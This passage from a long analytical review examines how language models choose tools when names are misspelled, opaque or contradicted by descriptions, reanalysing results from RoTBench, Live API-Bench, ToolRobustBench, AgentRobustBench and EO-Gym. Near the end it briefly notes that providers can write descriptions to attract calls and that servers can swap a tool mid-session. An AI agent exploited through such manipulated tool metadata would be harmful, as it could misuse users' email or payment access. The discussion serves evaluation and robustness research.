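Matching recovered almost nothing. Lee and colleagues explain that it often fails to find the tool the model meant. It also can't help when the answer contains no readable name, or when the model has chosen a real but wrong tool. (The other version of the method lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from 12.4% to 4.8%. A repair that changes only invalid names shouldn't be able to do that, so something else probably went wrong in that run.)

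The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the results on the MetaTool task with similar tools, where renaming raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 61.5% to 70.4% but shared-word matching raised it only to 61.8%. If the model had mostly been writing slight variants of the correct names, matching should have corrected many of them. Either its invented names were very different from the real ones, or many errors in that group weren't invented names.

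Matching might do much better with typos, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this. Deleting two letters from `predOict_aTge` gives `predict_age`, so a method that counts changed letters would probably find the right name. A method that looks for shared whole words wouldn't, because the two names have none in common.

### What constrained decoding reveals

Constrained decoding can help diagnose errors as well as repair them. The model can still pick the wrong tool, but it can't invent one or answer in an unreadable format. An error that disappears under the constraint was therefore probably an error in the form of the call.

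By this test, errors of form account for more than half of Qwen2.5-7B's failures on RoTBench. Nearest-name matching, which repairs names but not formats, recovered none of the 28.6 points that the constraint added. Most of those points must have come from correcting unusable formats, or names too far from the right one for matching to work.

But constraining the answer to a list of permitted names made Qwen2.5-3B worse at saying that no tool fits. Its score fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, even though "None" was on the list. Lee and colleagues suspect that the list pushes the model towards calling a tool. The other three models held steady or improved.

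A constraint both limits which names the model can write and cuts its answer short. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) tested these effects separately on three Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean. Each model saw 200 requests that none of ten candidate tools could handle, and the same 200 requests with a suitable tool in the list. The models could write freely, had to stop after one line, or had to stop after one line and choose one of the ten names or "None".

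Compared with free writing, the full constraint reduced correct refusals in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and clearly increased them in none. It improved the choice of tool in all six. For the 4-billion-parameter model in English, tool selection rose from 12.9% with free writing to 66.6% with the one-line limit and 72.5% with the restriction on names. The restriction on names therefore added only about 6 of the 60 points gained. The starting score is probably low because the scoring rule rejects any answer that mentions more than one tool, as a long explanation easily can.

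Lee also checked 698 cases where the restriction turned a wrong answer into a correct refusal. In 545 of them, the earlier output contained no readable answer. This supports the view that constraints mostly repair the form of an answer and do little to improve the model's judgement. It also means that the 28.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B can't simply be read as the share of cases where the model knew the right tool but failed to write its name.

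Forcing a valid name can also damage the rest of the call. Qi found that it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 82.5% to 63.5% when the model had reasoned for 32 tokens. The model chose the right tool every time, and all the failures were in the arguments. Qi blames the drop on inserting the name into the answer as fixed text. Without reasoning, the smaller 1.5B model still chose a real tool, but the wrong one, in 24.5% of tasks under the constraint. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of the same limit in models that don't write strictly from left to right. Every call was valid, but some had the wrong argument values, such as a location that included a landmark the user had mentioned only in brackets.

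### What a score of zero can mean

Exact matching gives zero to a model that misinterpreted the request, one that corrected a typo, one that miscopied a random string and one that put the right answer in the wrong format. That is fair if a developer wants to know whether a call will run, but it doesn't show a researcher whether models use descriptions, because the last three models may have used them correctly. Zheng and colleagues diagnose tool selection and parameter filling as separate stages, which helps to locate an error. To recognise a correction, a test would also have to record which listed name is most similar to the invented one.

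A more direct test would run every noise level with and without constrained decoding. If the constraint restored accuracy with typos to the level reached with the original names, the models had mostly been miscopying the names. If accuracy with random names stayed low, the models were probably failing to identify the tools. No study seems to have run this test. Lee and colleagues come closest, but they applied the constraint only to the original names and their own renamed versions, not to the noisy levels.

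The results would still need careful interpretation, because a constraint can turn a correction into a wrong choice. Suppose the list contains both `predOict_aTge` and `predict_gender`. If a model selects the age tool but starts to write its name as "predict", the constraint allows this but then forces it to complete the gender tool's name. Scoring each complete name by its probability, as Qi does, avoids this problem but is biased against misspelled names. They contain improbable letters, so they may get low scores even when the model has identified the right tool.

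## Meaningless names: can models work from descriptions alone?

A misspelled name usually still shows what a tool does, but a name like `func_12` doesn't, so the model has to find the right tool from its description and parameters. If those identify the tool clearly, a model that uses them should do as well as it would with meaningful names.

Some researchers replace tool names with numbered labels, some with random strings, and some with codes that look like a company's internal identifiers. Numbered labels are the easiest to copy, so errors with them are more likely to come from choosing the wrong tool than from miscopying its name. The drop in performance varies widely, even within Live API-Bench. Numbered labels barely affected agents on one of its collections of tools but left them with almost no successes on the other two.

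### Numbered labels on database tools

Elder, Murthi and colleagues (*Using Invocable APIs derived from NL2SQL datasets for LLM Tool-Calling Evaluation*, 2025) built the three collections in Live API-Bench from BIRD, a set of real databases with human-written questions and a query that answers each question.

Suppose a question asks for magnet schools with more than 500 test takers. In the REST-BIRD collection, one specialised tool answers it. In SLOT-BIRD, the agent has seven general tools and must filter the table by school type and again by number of test takers, then retrieve the right column. SEL-BIRD splits the general tools into narrower ones, such as `select_data_greater_than`, and adds a separate retrieval tool for every column.

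| Collection | Average candidate list | Calls per question | Correct answers, original names | Correct answers, numbered labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST-BIRD | 125 tools | 1 | 32–50% | slightly lower |
| SEL-BIRD | 49 tools | 2.9 | 5–17% | near zero |
| SLOT-BIRD | 7 tools | 2.7 | 6–15% | near zero |

The ranges cover four agents, built on Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, each of which could take up to ten steps. Elder and colleagues ran three agents on the renamed tools. They also renamed the parameters `ARG_1`, `ARG_2` and so on.

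An agent guessing among 125 tools would pick the right one less than 1% of the time, so the REST-BIRD agents must have identified the tools from the text that remained. But the test was easier than the number of tools suggests, because a language model, Mistral Large, wrote the tools to answer the benchmark's own questions and also wrote their descriptions. As a result, the tool for a question about the free meal ratio in some county has a description that includes the phrase "free meal count ratio for a given county". Ordinary documentation has to cover many possible requests and rarely matches one so closely.

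The original names were also awkward. One of them, `get_mail_street_highest_frpm_v1_bird_california_schools_mail_street_highest_frpm_get`, is 84 characters long, and tools for the same database share a good part of their names. Changing such a name to `FUNC_3` removes information but makes it much easier for the agent to copy, which could have made up for some of the lost meaning.

The paper's own example of a renamed tool raises a more serious doubt. The name has become `FUNC_0`, but the record still contains the tool's web path, ending in `california_schools/free_meal_count_ratio`. The parameter has become `ARG_1` but still has the title "County Name". If the agents saw the whole record, they could still read most of the original name. The tools in the other two collections are Python functions with no web path, so this leak might account for part of the difference between the collections.

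### Why the generic tools failed

Vague descriptions can't be the whole explanation for the collapse on SLOT-BIRD and SEL-BIRD. The description of `sort_data` states that the tool sorts data by a chosen key, and what it returns for lists, tables and grouped tables. An agent that read this could tell sorting from filtering whatever the tool was called.

The renaming may have made some descriptions inaccurate. The description of `sort_data` refers to one of its parameters as `key_name`. In their example of a renamed tool, Elder and colleagues changed the parameter's name but not the description. If they did the same with `sort_data`, its description referred to a parameter that the agent couldn't find.

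The agents were also close to failing with the original names. GPT-4o got stuck repeating a step in 54% of SLOT-BIRD tasks, compared with 1% in REST-BIRD. The questions themselves weren't the main obstacle, since Llama 3.3 70B answered 45% of them by writing a database query directly, but none when it had to write out the whole sequence of SLOT-BIRD calls at once. A small extra difficulty at each step could therefore be enough to make the agents fail the few tasks they still completed.

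Elder and colleagues also varied the length of the REST-BIRD candidate lists, always keeping the right tool in them. The GPT-4o agent answered 50% of the questions with the full lists and up to 71% with shorter ones, some only a tenth as long. This gain of up to 21 points was larger than the slight difference that losing the names made.

### Random strings and a small specialised model

Lin and colleagues noticed that specialised function-calling models performed unevenly across benchmarks. For example, xLAM-7B-fc scored 79.41 on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), slightly ahead of two competitors, but only 57.5 on the Nexus Raven benchmark, well behind both. The researchers suspected that such models had learned the naming conventions in their training data and struggled when a benchmark used different ones.

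The Hammer paper tested whether xLAM-1B-fc, one of the smaller xLAM models, could work from descriptions alone. It replaced all function and parameter names in the Seal-Tools benchmark with random strings but kept the descriptions, which still contained everything needed to make the calls. The model's performance "dropped significantly". Performance fell much less for Hammer, the paper's own model, whose training included randomised names.

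Unlike the agents on SLOT-BIRD, the small xLAM model scored high enough with the original names that its scores could drop a lot. Its F1 scores, which penalize both missing and surplus calls, were 90.74 for choosing functions and 80.43 for complete calls. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model relied too much on names. It probably did, but random strings also make calls harder in other ways.

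A model of this size may have trouble copying a random string even when it has chosen the right function. Hammer's training involved both copying such strings and reading descriptions, so either skill could explain its smaller loss.

The test also changed tool and parameter names together, so it is hard to tell which change caused a poor score for complete calls. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a tool's name into the model's answer, deliberately picking a tool that didn't suit the request. With ordinary parameter names, 70% of Gemma 3 4B's calls fitted the named tool's schema. When the parameters were renamed `p1`, `p2` and so on, only 10% did. The effect might be smaller with a tool that suits the request, but the result shows that renamed parameters can cause errors in a small model even when it doesn't have to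 choose a tool.

The neutral-name rerun of RoTBench by Tajdini and colleagues avoids most of these problems, since its labels are easy to copy and the Clean level leaves the parameters unchanged. The three models tested lost 6 to 10 points in fully correct calls. This is probably a better estimate of how much meaningful tool names help small models, at least with RoTBench's descriptions.

### Opaque codes and newer models

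ToolRobustBench tests larger and more recent models. Zheng and colleagues wrote 40 small tools for tasks such as checking the weather, converting units, searching files and managing support tickets. Each tool always returns the same result for the same arguments, so a change in a live service can't affect the scores. The main experiment uses 16 of the tools and 48 requests. A call counts as a success only if the tool, the arguments and the result are all correct.

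In one request, for example, a user asks how to get from a hotel to an expo by metro, "not just the time". The right tool is `calculate_route`, but `estimate_travel_time` takes exactly the same parameters, so without meaningful names a model can tell the two apart only by their descriptions.

The name changes come in three strengths. A light change gives the tool another readable name, and stronger ones use semi-opaque identifiers or codes that look internal to a company. The descriptions and parameters stay the same. Zheng and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, and Qwen-Plus. On average, the models succeeded in 97.9% of cases with nothing changed and 93.0% with changed names.

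The apparent drop of 4.9 points understates how much a meaningless name lowers the success rate, partly because the 97.9% baseline includes undisturbed runs of other kinds of task, in which the model has to interpret what a tool returns. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in only 75% of one such set. The seven models averaged 99.4% in the undisturbed runs that correspond to the interface changes, and their success rate with changed names was 6.4 points lower than that.

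The average also includes the readable names, which caused almost no trouble. Zheng and colleagues don't list success by strength for name changes alone, but their other figures allow a close estimate:

- The seven models faced 1,008 cases with changed names, 336 at each strength. A success rate of 93.0% means 71 failures.
- At the light strength, the models failed only five times across all three kinds of interface change, which also include rewritten descriptions and tools made to resemble each other.
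- So at least 66 of the 71 failures came from the 672 cases with stronger name changes.

That puts success with the stronger changes at about 90%, a drop of 9 or 10 points, so most current models in this test could find most tools without a readable name.

Those mistakes look more like failures to recognise a tool than failures to copy its name. Zheng and colleagues traced 89% of all failures with interface changes to the choice of tool. When they showed GPT-5.4-mini a readable alias beside each altered name in 30 tasks with interface changes, its successes rose from 21 to 30. If the scoring still required the altered name, the model had to copy the same text as before, and the alias helped by making the tools easier to tell apart.

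### Comparing the drop with RoTBench's

RoTBench's largest drops, of around 20 points, come from levels that include swapped names, so they don't measure the effect of meaningless names. Its Medium level, which uses reversed names and random strings, is a fairer comparison. The six original models lost only 4 points there on average, less than the newer models lost in ToolRobustBench.

But Medium changes the right tool's name in only about a quarter of its cases, while ToolRobustBench applies its change in every case. The estimated loss in that quarter of Medium's cases was 17 points, whereas the newer models lost 9 or 10 points with opaque names. The newer models did better, but by less than the headline figures for the two benchmarks suggest.

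Stronger models are one likely reason. Even in 2024, GPT-4 lost nothing at the Medium level, whereas the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost 26 points in a later rerun. The two results come from different set-ups, and part of Llama's loss probably came from copying or formatting, but differences between the models probably explain part of a gap this large.

A shorter list of tools can't be the reason if the models saw all 16 of ToolRobustBench's tools each time, as its design implies. RoTBench's candidate lists average only 8.5 tools.

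The tools may have been easier to tell apart, though. Zheng and colleagues wrote the schemas by hand, and all but one of the models got every undisturbed interface task right. On RoTBench's Clean level, where at least one request fits two tools equally well, GPT-4 chose the expected tool in 80% of cases and the students in 89%. Losing one clue should matter less when the documentation makes the right answer as clear as ToolRobustBench's does.

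ToolRobustBench's milder renaming explains part of the difference in the headline figures, since a third of its new names are readable. It may also explain some of the remaining gap, because a semi-opaque identifier can keep a fragment of meaning that a random string lacks. To separate the effect of the models' abilities from that of the documentation's quality, researchers would need to run the same recent models on RoTBench's Medium level and count only the cases in which the right tool's name changed.

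### Near-synonyms in satellite analysis

The renaming test in *EO-Gym* is milder still, replacing only the first word of each name with a near-synonym. It covers one model, EO-GYM-4B, which the developers had trained on 7,642 worked examples of satellite analysis that used the original tool names.

The new names made almost no difference. The model answered 65% of the questions on its first attempt with the original names and 66% with the new ones. Given three attempts, it reached 74% and 75% respectively. The share of attempts that used all the expected tools stayed at 76%. The test had 1,436 questions, enough to make a large loss obvious.

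The developers conclude that the model had learned what the tools do, not just memorised their names. The result is evidence against memorising exact strings, but it doesn't show that the model reads descriptions, because the rest of each name still indicates what the tool does. The original-name scores also come from the main benchmark setting, which gives the model only the tools relevant to the task. If the renamed run used the same setting, as seems likely, the model had few wrong tools to confuse with the right one.

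Another experiment in *EO-Gym* comes closer to testing unfamiliar tools, although the tools kept meaningful names. The developers trained separate versions of the model without examples of certain tools or question types, then tested each version on what its training had left out. On tasks that fetch historical images with withheld tools, first-attempt success rose from 5.7% before training to 10.9% after it. In a test that reversed the direction of switching between optical and radar images, first-attempt success fell from 73.1% to 71.2%. Training therefore helped somewhat with unfamiliar tools, but much less than the unchanged scores after renaming might suggest.

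### When a description is enough

The number of tools seems to matter less than how well the description distinguishes the right tool from similar ones. The REST-BIRD agents managed with 125 numbered labels because each description was specific, though the leaked paths may have helped them. A short list can be harder if it contains two tools that do nearly the same thing and differ mainly in their names.

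Models can choose the wrong tool when the candidates are similar, even if every name is intact. Wu and colleagues gave three small models requests from MetaTool, each with ten similar candidate tools. Gemma 3 4B chose the right tool 72% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 75% and Qwen 3 4B 57%. On BFCL requests, which had fewer candidates, Gemma chose correctly 92% of the time and Llama 90%.

ToolRobustBench offers a more controlled comparison because the requests and models stay the same. Making the names and descriptions of neighbouring tools more alike lowered the success rate somewhat more than changing the names did. Zheng and colleagues' averages imply a success rate of 89.7% for the first change and 93.0% for the second.

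A model's success with ordinary names is a poor guide to how well it will perform with opaque ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini both got every task right when the interface was unchanged. Under the strongest interface changes, which include altered descriptions and similar neighbouring tools as well as opaque names, Claude succeeded in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 72.9%. The larger model in a family doesn't always score higher, either. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 90.3% under these changes and DeepSeek V4 Pro 85.4%, although a gap that small could be due to chance. A developer who expects opaque names would learn more by testing the model on them than by comparing ordinary benchmark scores.

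## Misleading names: when the name and the description disagree

A misleading name gives the model a false clue about what a tool does, rather than just removing a clue as a random name does. If the weather tool is called `create_event`, its name and description suggest different uses, and the model's choice of tool shows which one it followed. Misleading names usually consist of ordinary words, so copying errors are less likely to obscure the result than with random strings.

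### Three tools with their names rotated

Suppose the candidate list has a weather tool, an email tool and a calendar tool, and a researcher rotates their names:

| Name | Description | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| `get_weather` | Sends an email to one person. | `to`, `subject`, `body` |
| `send_email` | Adds an event to the calendar. | `title`, `start_time` |
| `create_event` | Reports present temperature and sky conditions for one place. | `location`, `units` |

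The right tool for the Oslo question is now `create_event`. A model that follows names calls `get_weather`, which sends emails. Neither the name nor the description of the third tool, `send_email`, fits the request, so a model that picks it is probably guessing. A rotation works better than a random shuffle, which would leave the weather tool with its own name a third of the time and so create no conflict in those cases.

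Suppose two models each answer 60 requests, 20 for each tool. Their name-following rate is the share of requests for which they pick the tool with the fitting name:

| | Picks by description (correct) | Picks by name | Picks that fit neither | Accuracy | Name-following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 | 27 | 9 | 40% | 45% |
| Model B | 24 | 18 | 18 | 40% | 30% |

Models A and B are equally accurate but behave very differently. If a guessing model picks each of the three tools equally often, Model A's 9 picks that fit neither the name nor the description imply 27 guesses, 9 for each tool. In the remaining cases, it followed the name 18 times and the description 15 times. By the same estimate, Model B's 18 such picks imply 54 guesses, which account for its entire 30% name-following rate. It followed the description in the remaining 6 cases.

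RoTBench creates the same kind of conflict between name and description by swapping tool names. GPT-4's estimated accuracy with swapped names was 40%, but the published scores don't show which wrong tools it picked, so we can't tell how many of its errors came from following the name instead of the description.

The rotated example also has a weakness, because the parameters stayed with their tools and a model could use them to identify the right one. To test only the conflict between names and descriptions, the researcher would have to give all three tools the same parameters, such as a single field called `input`.

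### AgentRobustBench

AgentRobustBench, called RobustBench-TC in an earlier version, includes a milder conflict, in which the wrong tool can do the job but its name suggests something, such as a low price, that its description contradicts. In *When Simulation Lies*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built it from 199 tasks in five existing benchmarks: 74 from API-Bank, 51 from ToolEyes, 32 from BFCL and 21 each from RoTBench and ToolAlpaca. They applied 22 types of perturbation wherever a source allowed it, which gave 3,522 altered cases.

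They tested OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including two they trained themselves on perturbed examples. They scored the tool name and arguments with fixed rules rather than a language model judge.

Typos in the request and paraphrased requests or descriptions together lowered every model's score by less than 5 points on average. Duplicate or similar tools mostly lowered scores by 10 to 20 points, and runtime errors such as a timeout on the first call lowered them by about 30. The largest losses, about 41 points on average, came from six changes to the names and descriptions that a model uses to tell similar tools apart.

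All six add a near-copy of a tool to the list, and four also add a wish to the user's request. In the examples below, one user wants a calendar entry for lunch with friends, and another wants to look up a gene mutation.

| Type | Added to the request | Tool marked correct | Rival tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, telling suffix | "Please use a cost-effective option" | `AddAgenda` | A copy with a suffix such as `_Budget` |
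| Speed, telling suffix | "Please use the quickest method" | `AddAgenda` | A copy with a suffix such as `_Fast` |
| Cost, neutral suffix | A wish for the cheapest available tool | `AddAgenda` | `AddAgenda_1` |
| Speed, neutral suffix | "Please use the quickest method" | `AddAgenda` | `AddAgenda_1` |
| Cost, abbreviated name | Nothing | `mut_type.find` | `mutation_type.find` |
| Speed, abbreviated name | Nothing | `mut_type.find` | `mutation_type.find` |

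The cost types use misleading descriptions, and the speed types use notes about response time. The suffixes in the first two rows come from the paper's general account of the design, but its examples of those two types show `AddAgenda_1`, as the neutral examples do. The examples may be wrong, because most models scored clearly lower on the types with telling suffixes, which would be surprising if those types used the same tool names as the neutral ones.

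### Large drops, and an exception

These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models. LoopTool and MUA-RL are open models trained for tool use by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful calls.

| Model | Clean | Cost, telling | Speed, telling | Cost, neutral | Speed, neutral | Cost, abbreviated | Speed, abbreviated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4 | 37.3 | 30.4 | 48.0 | 44.1 | 9.7 | 14.6 |
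| MUA-RL-8B | 67.8 | 32.4 | 27.5 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 10.4 | 17.4 |
| MUA-RL-14B | 62.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 | 44.1 | 44.1 | 11.8 | 17.4 |
| o4-mini | 70.9 | 60.8 | 56.9 | 54.9 | 57.8 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

Over all six types, o4-mini lost 32.6 points, fewer than most of the models. Abbreviated names consistently gave the worst results.

The most common error, which Zhou and colleagues call "name bias", is picking a tool whose name suggests efficiency although its description lists a higher cost. They don't say what share of the errors this explains, but comparing the telling and neutral suffixes gives an idea of how much the names matter. In the cost types, the 21 models averaged 31.6% with telling suffixes and 41.1% with neutral ones, and 18 of them did better with neutral suffixes. The exceptions were o4-mini and the two models trained on perturbed examples, but for all three the difference was small enough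 to be due to chance.

The average difference of nearly 10 points is the benchmark's best evidence that misleading names make models more likely to choose a tool, since the two types are otherwise alike by design. In the printed examples, though, one request is for a cost-effective option and the other is for the cheapest available tool, so a small part of the difference could come from the wording.

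Some models were affected much more than average. On the cost cases, Qwen3-32B got 63.7% right with the neutral suffix, the best score of any model, but only 34.3% with the telling one. It scored 59.8% when the telling suffix concerned speed. With 102 cases per type, each score has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the gap between cost and speed is probably real. It is unclear why a name like `_Budget` would affect this model more than one like `_Fast`.

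### Is the right tool identifiable?

In the four types with suffixes, a careful reader should be able to find the right tool if the descriptions state the costs or response times truthfully. Zhou and colleagues imply that they do when discussing name bias, but their summary of the design places the "misleading description" on the correct tool. Taken literally, this would mean that reading the description could lead a model away from the right answer. The printed examples of these types list only the tools' names, so they don't show whether the descriptions are truthful.

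The high scores don't show whether models read the descriptions either. In all four types, the right tool keeps its original name and the rival's name has something added, so a model that always picks the plainest name would be right without comparing any costs. The same model would fail every time in the two abbreviated types, where the original name is always wrong. This is roughly o4-mini's pattern, so its good scores with suffixes may not come from reading descriptions. A better test would make the suffixed tool the cheaper one in half the cases.

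More seriously, in the abbreviated types the benchmark can reject a call that it accepts in the clean version. In one of them, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the list contains both `country_info.capital` and a new tool, `cou_info.cap`, but the benchmark marks only the new one as correct. A 3-billion-parameter model called `country_info.capital` with Brazil as the country and scored zero, although the same call had earned it full marks in the clean version.

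Zhou and colleagues blame name bias, arguing that the model could have identified `cou_info.cap` from its description. But the request mentions neither cost nor speed, and the original tool still looks suitable. Unless the benchmark also changed the original tool's description so that it no longer fits, both tools do the job, and the model reasonably chose the readable name over the abbreviated one, even though its choice doesn't match the answer key.

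The two abbreviated types strongly affect the average because they make up 41% of the cases. This share is inferred from the reported percentages, which fit 144 cases for each abbreviated type and 102 for each type with suffixes. These counts add up to the 696 cases the paper gives for the whole group. The table below shows how much the drop shrinks without the abbreviated types.

| Model | Drop over all six types | Drop without abbreviated names |
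|---|---|---|
| LoopTool-8B | 42.9 | 31.4 |
| MUA-RL-8B | 40.1 | 30.3 |
| MUA-RL-14B | 33.4 | 22.9 |
| o4-mini | 32.6 | 13.3 |

List order may also have influenced the results. In the printed examples of all six types, the right tool is listed after the wrong one. The examples cover only two tasks, so this may be a coincidence. But Li and colleagues found that models can strongly prefer the first-listed tool. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models picked the first one in at least 92% of trials.

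### Different tasks before and after

The drops compare scores on different sets of tasks. The clean score covers all 199 tasks, but the scores for the six metadata types leave out the 51 from ToolEyes, which don't have a single correct tool to build a rival for. If a model scored lower on the ToolEyes tasks than on the rest, they reduced its clean score and made its drop look too small, while a higher score on them made the drop look too large.

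For o4-mini, the effect could be several points in either direction. It solved 141 of the 199 clean tasks. If it solved half of the ToolEyes tasks, its clean accuracy on the other four sources was 78%, and its drop should be about 40 points instead of 32.6. If it solved 90% of the ToolEyes tasks, its clean accuracy on the other sources was 64%, and its drop should be about 26 points.

One result suggests that the ToolEyes tasks were hard, at least for MUA-RL-32B. This model scored 68.3% on the clean set and between 72% and 74% on four of the five types that add a second tool with the same name as the right one. Zhou and colleagues attribute such gains to the extra tools, which they say help to tell the options apart. But those types also leave out ToolEyes, so the scores may be higher simply because tasks on which the model did badly are missing. If so, the published drops from misleading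 metadata are somewhat too small for this model.

Three of these six types, the speed type with a telling suffix and both abbreviated types, are also less closely linked to real failures than the others. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that no bug report matches these three exactly. They built them from related problems and from published evidence that the wording of descriptions affects which tool a model chooses.

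### How far names and descriptions can be separated

AgentRobustBench can isolate the effect of a telling suffix but not the effect of the descriptions. Average accuracy falls from 66.3% on the clean tasks to 41.1% on the neutral cost type. But besides changing a description, the neutral type adds a rival tool, lengthens the request and draws on a different mix of tasks. To isolate the description's effect, the benchmark would need a version with the same rival tool and request but with the costs reversed.

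Li and colleagues separated the effects of names and descriptions. They offered models two email tools with different server names, tool names, descriptions and parameters, and tested every combination of these features in both orders. With 50 requests for each of the 32 arrangements, they ran 1,600 trials per model. They then estimated how much each difference changed the odds of a tool being chosen.

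Changing the tool name multiplied the odds by about 5 at most. A fuller description, which explained the parameters or the result, multiplied them by about 30 for Qwen3.7-Plus. For GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the parameters mattered most, but descriptions still mattered more than tool names. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were too imprecise to rank.

But all the names in this experiment suited the task. A model choosing between two good names has no strong reason to prefer either, so the small effect doesn't show that a false name would be harmless.

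Swapping tools' descriptions but not their names also creates a mismatch. *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of how models choose among interchangeable tools, found that this shifted about a third of Gemini's selections, though the shift varied widely. Scrambling the most popular tool's description shifted about 42%. Gemini was clearly using the descriptions, since a model that read only names would have chosen as before.

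The best evidence on how recent models handle a misleading name concerns a parameter. The models stopped avoiding the email tool with a `recipient_id` field when Li and colleagues gave both tools' fields the same description. Once the field had a description, the models apparently relied on it more than on the name.

Without an explanation, the misleading name could lead models to choose a tool that couldn't do what the user asked. In another test, the user wanted to copy someone in on an email, and only one of two tools had a `cc` field. All five models chose that tool every time, even when it came second in the list. But when its `to` field was named `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials and otherwise called the tool that couldn't send the copy.

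### Size from 8 to 32 billion parameters

Three model families in AgentRobustBench come in more than one size, from 8 to 32 billion parameters. The next table gives their accuracy in per cent and their drops in percentage points. MUA-RL and LoopTool were developed from Qwen3, a general-purpose family.

| Model | Clean | All six types | Drop | Cost, telling suffix | Cost, neutral suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
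| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 26.4 | 40.9 | 32.4 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.9 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 33.3 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 38.8 | 36.6 | 34.3 | 63.7 |
| MUA-RL-8B | 67.8 | 27.7 | 40.1 | 32.4 | 45.1 |
| MUA-RL-14B | 62.8 | 29.5 | 33.4 | 38.2 | 44.1 |
| MUA-RL-32B | 68.3 | 28.6 | 39.7 | 35.3 | 42.2 |
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4 | 28.4 | 42.9 | 37.3 | 48.0 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9 | 27.0 | 50.9 | 33.3 | 42.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't close the gap, and the figures support this. LoopTool's drop grew by 8 points between the smallest and the largest model, mostly because the largest did better on the clean tasks, while accuracy on the altered tasks hardly changed. With a telling suffix in the cost type, all eight models scored between 32% and 38%, whatever their size.

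Qwen3-32B is a partial exception. It did much better than the smaller Qwen3 models with a neutral suffix, and also with a telling suffix about speed, where it scored 59.8% against 25.5% for the 8B model and 28.4% for the 14B model. The average over all six types understates this improvement because so many of the cases have abbreviated names. If the answer key marks sensible calls as wrong in those cases, a better model can't score much higher on them.

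It is also unclear whether the results apply to the strongest current models, because the only closed model tested is o4-mini, from 2025. ToolRobustBench covers newer models, but Zheng and colleagues measure how those models cope with missing clues, not how they choose between a name and a description that contradict each other.

### What a model should do about a conflict

Benchmarks reward a model for following the description over the name, and this is usually the right choice. A description has room to explain when a tool applies and when it doesn't, unlike a name of two or three words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building agents, calls the description the primary signal for choosing a tool. The parameters can help in doubtful cases. If a tool called `create_event` has a description about temperature and takes a `location` and `units`, both the description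 and the parameters suggest a weather tool.

But descriptions can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite a bug report about `search_onestop_flight`, a tool in the customer-service simulation τ-bench. According to its description, the tool returned direct flights, but the code returned flights with one stop. A model searching for a direct flight would have done better to rely on the name than on the description.

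Tool providers may also write some descriptions to attract calls. Earlier research reviewed by Li and colleagues found that editing a tool's description can increase its use more than tenfold. A dishonest provider can therefore easily exploit a model that always relies on descriptions.

Asking for clarification makes sense when a mistake could do harm, for example when one of the two candidate tools sends an email. A user who wants to know the temperature in Oslo, though, has probably never seen the schemas and can't say what `create_event` does. The user can still decide whether to risk an unwanted email, but only the developer can correct the schema. Benchmarks also tend to discourage questions. AgentRobustBench gives no credit for a reply without a readable tool call, so a model that asks a sensible question scores the same as one that picks the wrong tool.

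The case for declining is strongest when the mismatch might be a sign of tampering. One of the bug reports behind AgentRobustBench concerns servers that can replace a tool mid-session without the application noticing. If a tool's description no longer fits its name, a model with access to someone's email or bank account has good reason to stop and report the problem. But most mismatches probably come from careless documentation, and a model that refused to work whenever it found one would not be very useful.

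The best choice depends mainly on what happens if the model calls the wrong tool. A weather lookup changes nothing, so the model can call the tool whose description fits and check whether the result contains a temperature. It can't test a payment or email tool this way, because the call may send the money or the message before the model sees the result.

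## Renamed parameters and outdated examples

A tool's name helps a model choose from the candidate list. A parameter's name also helps it decide whether to write a number or text in that field, and in which unit and format. A model can therefore choose the right tool, copy every parameter name exactly and still send a value that the tool can't use.

Lin and colleagues give the example of a parameter called `timeout`, which sets how long to wait. In one tool it takes a whole number of seconds, so ten seconds is `10`. In another it takes text with a unit, such as `"10s"`. A model that mostly saw the first kind in training may write `10` for both. The second tool would probably reject `10`, which would expose the mistake. The mistake would be harder to notice if the tool took a whole number of milliseconds, because it would accept `10` and time out after a hundredth of a second.

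### What models infer from a parameter's name

Developers use different parameter names even for tools with the same name. Li and colleagues found 169 tools named `send_email` with 78 different sets of parameters between them, and the most common set appeared in less than 15% of the tools. About two thirds of these tools had only a brief description, so a model may have to rely mostly on the parameter names.

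Many of these differences are harmless. Li and colleagues gave five models a choice between two email tools that differed only in whether the message field was called `body` or `text`, and the models chose between them almost evenly. The name `text` suggests the same kind of value as `body`. The same models avoided `recipient_id`, which suggests a different kind of value from the name it replaces.

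The match between a tool's fields and the format of the request also affects which tool models choose. In another of these tests, one tool took the owner and name of a code repository in two fields, and the other took both in one field, as in `cedar-labs/web-dashboard`. All five models preferred the two-field tool when the request gave the owner and name separately. When the request gave the combined form, this preference weakened in every model, and Qwen3.7-Plus switched to the one-field tool.

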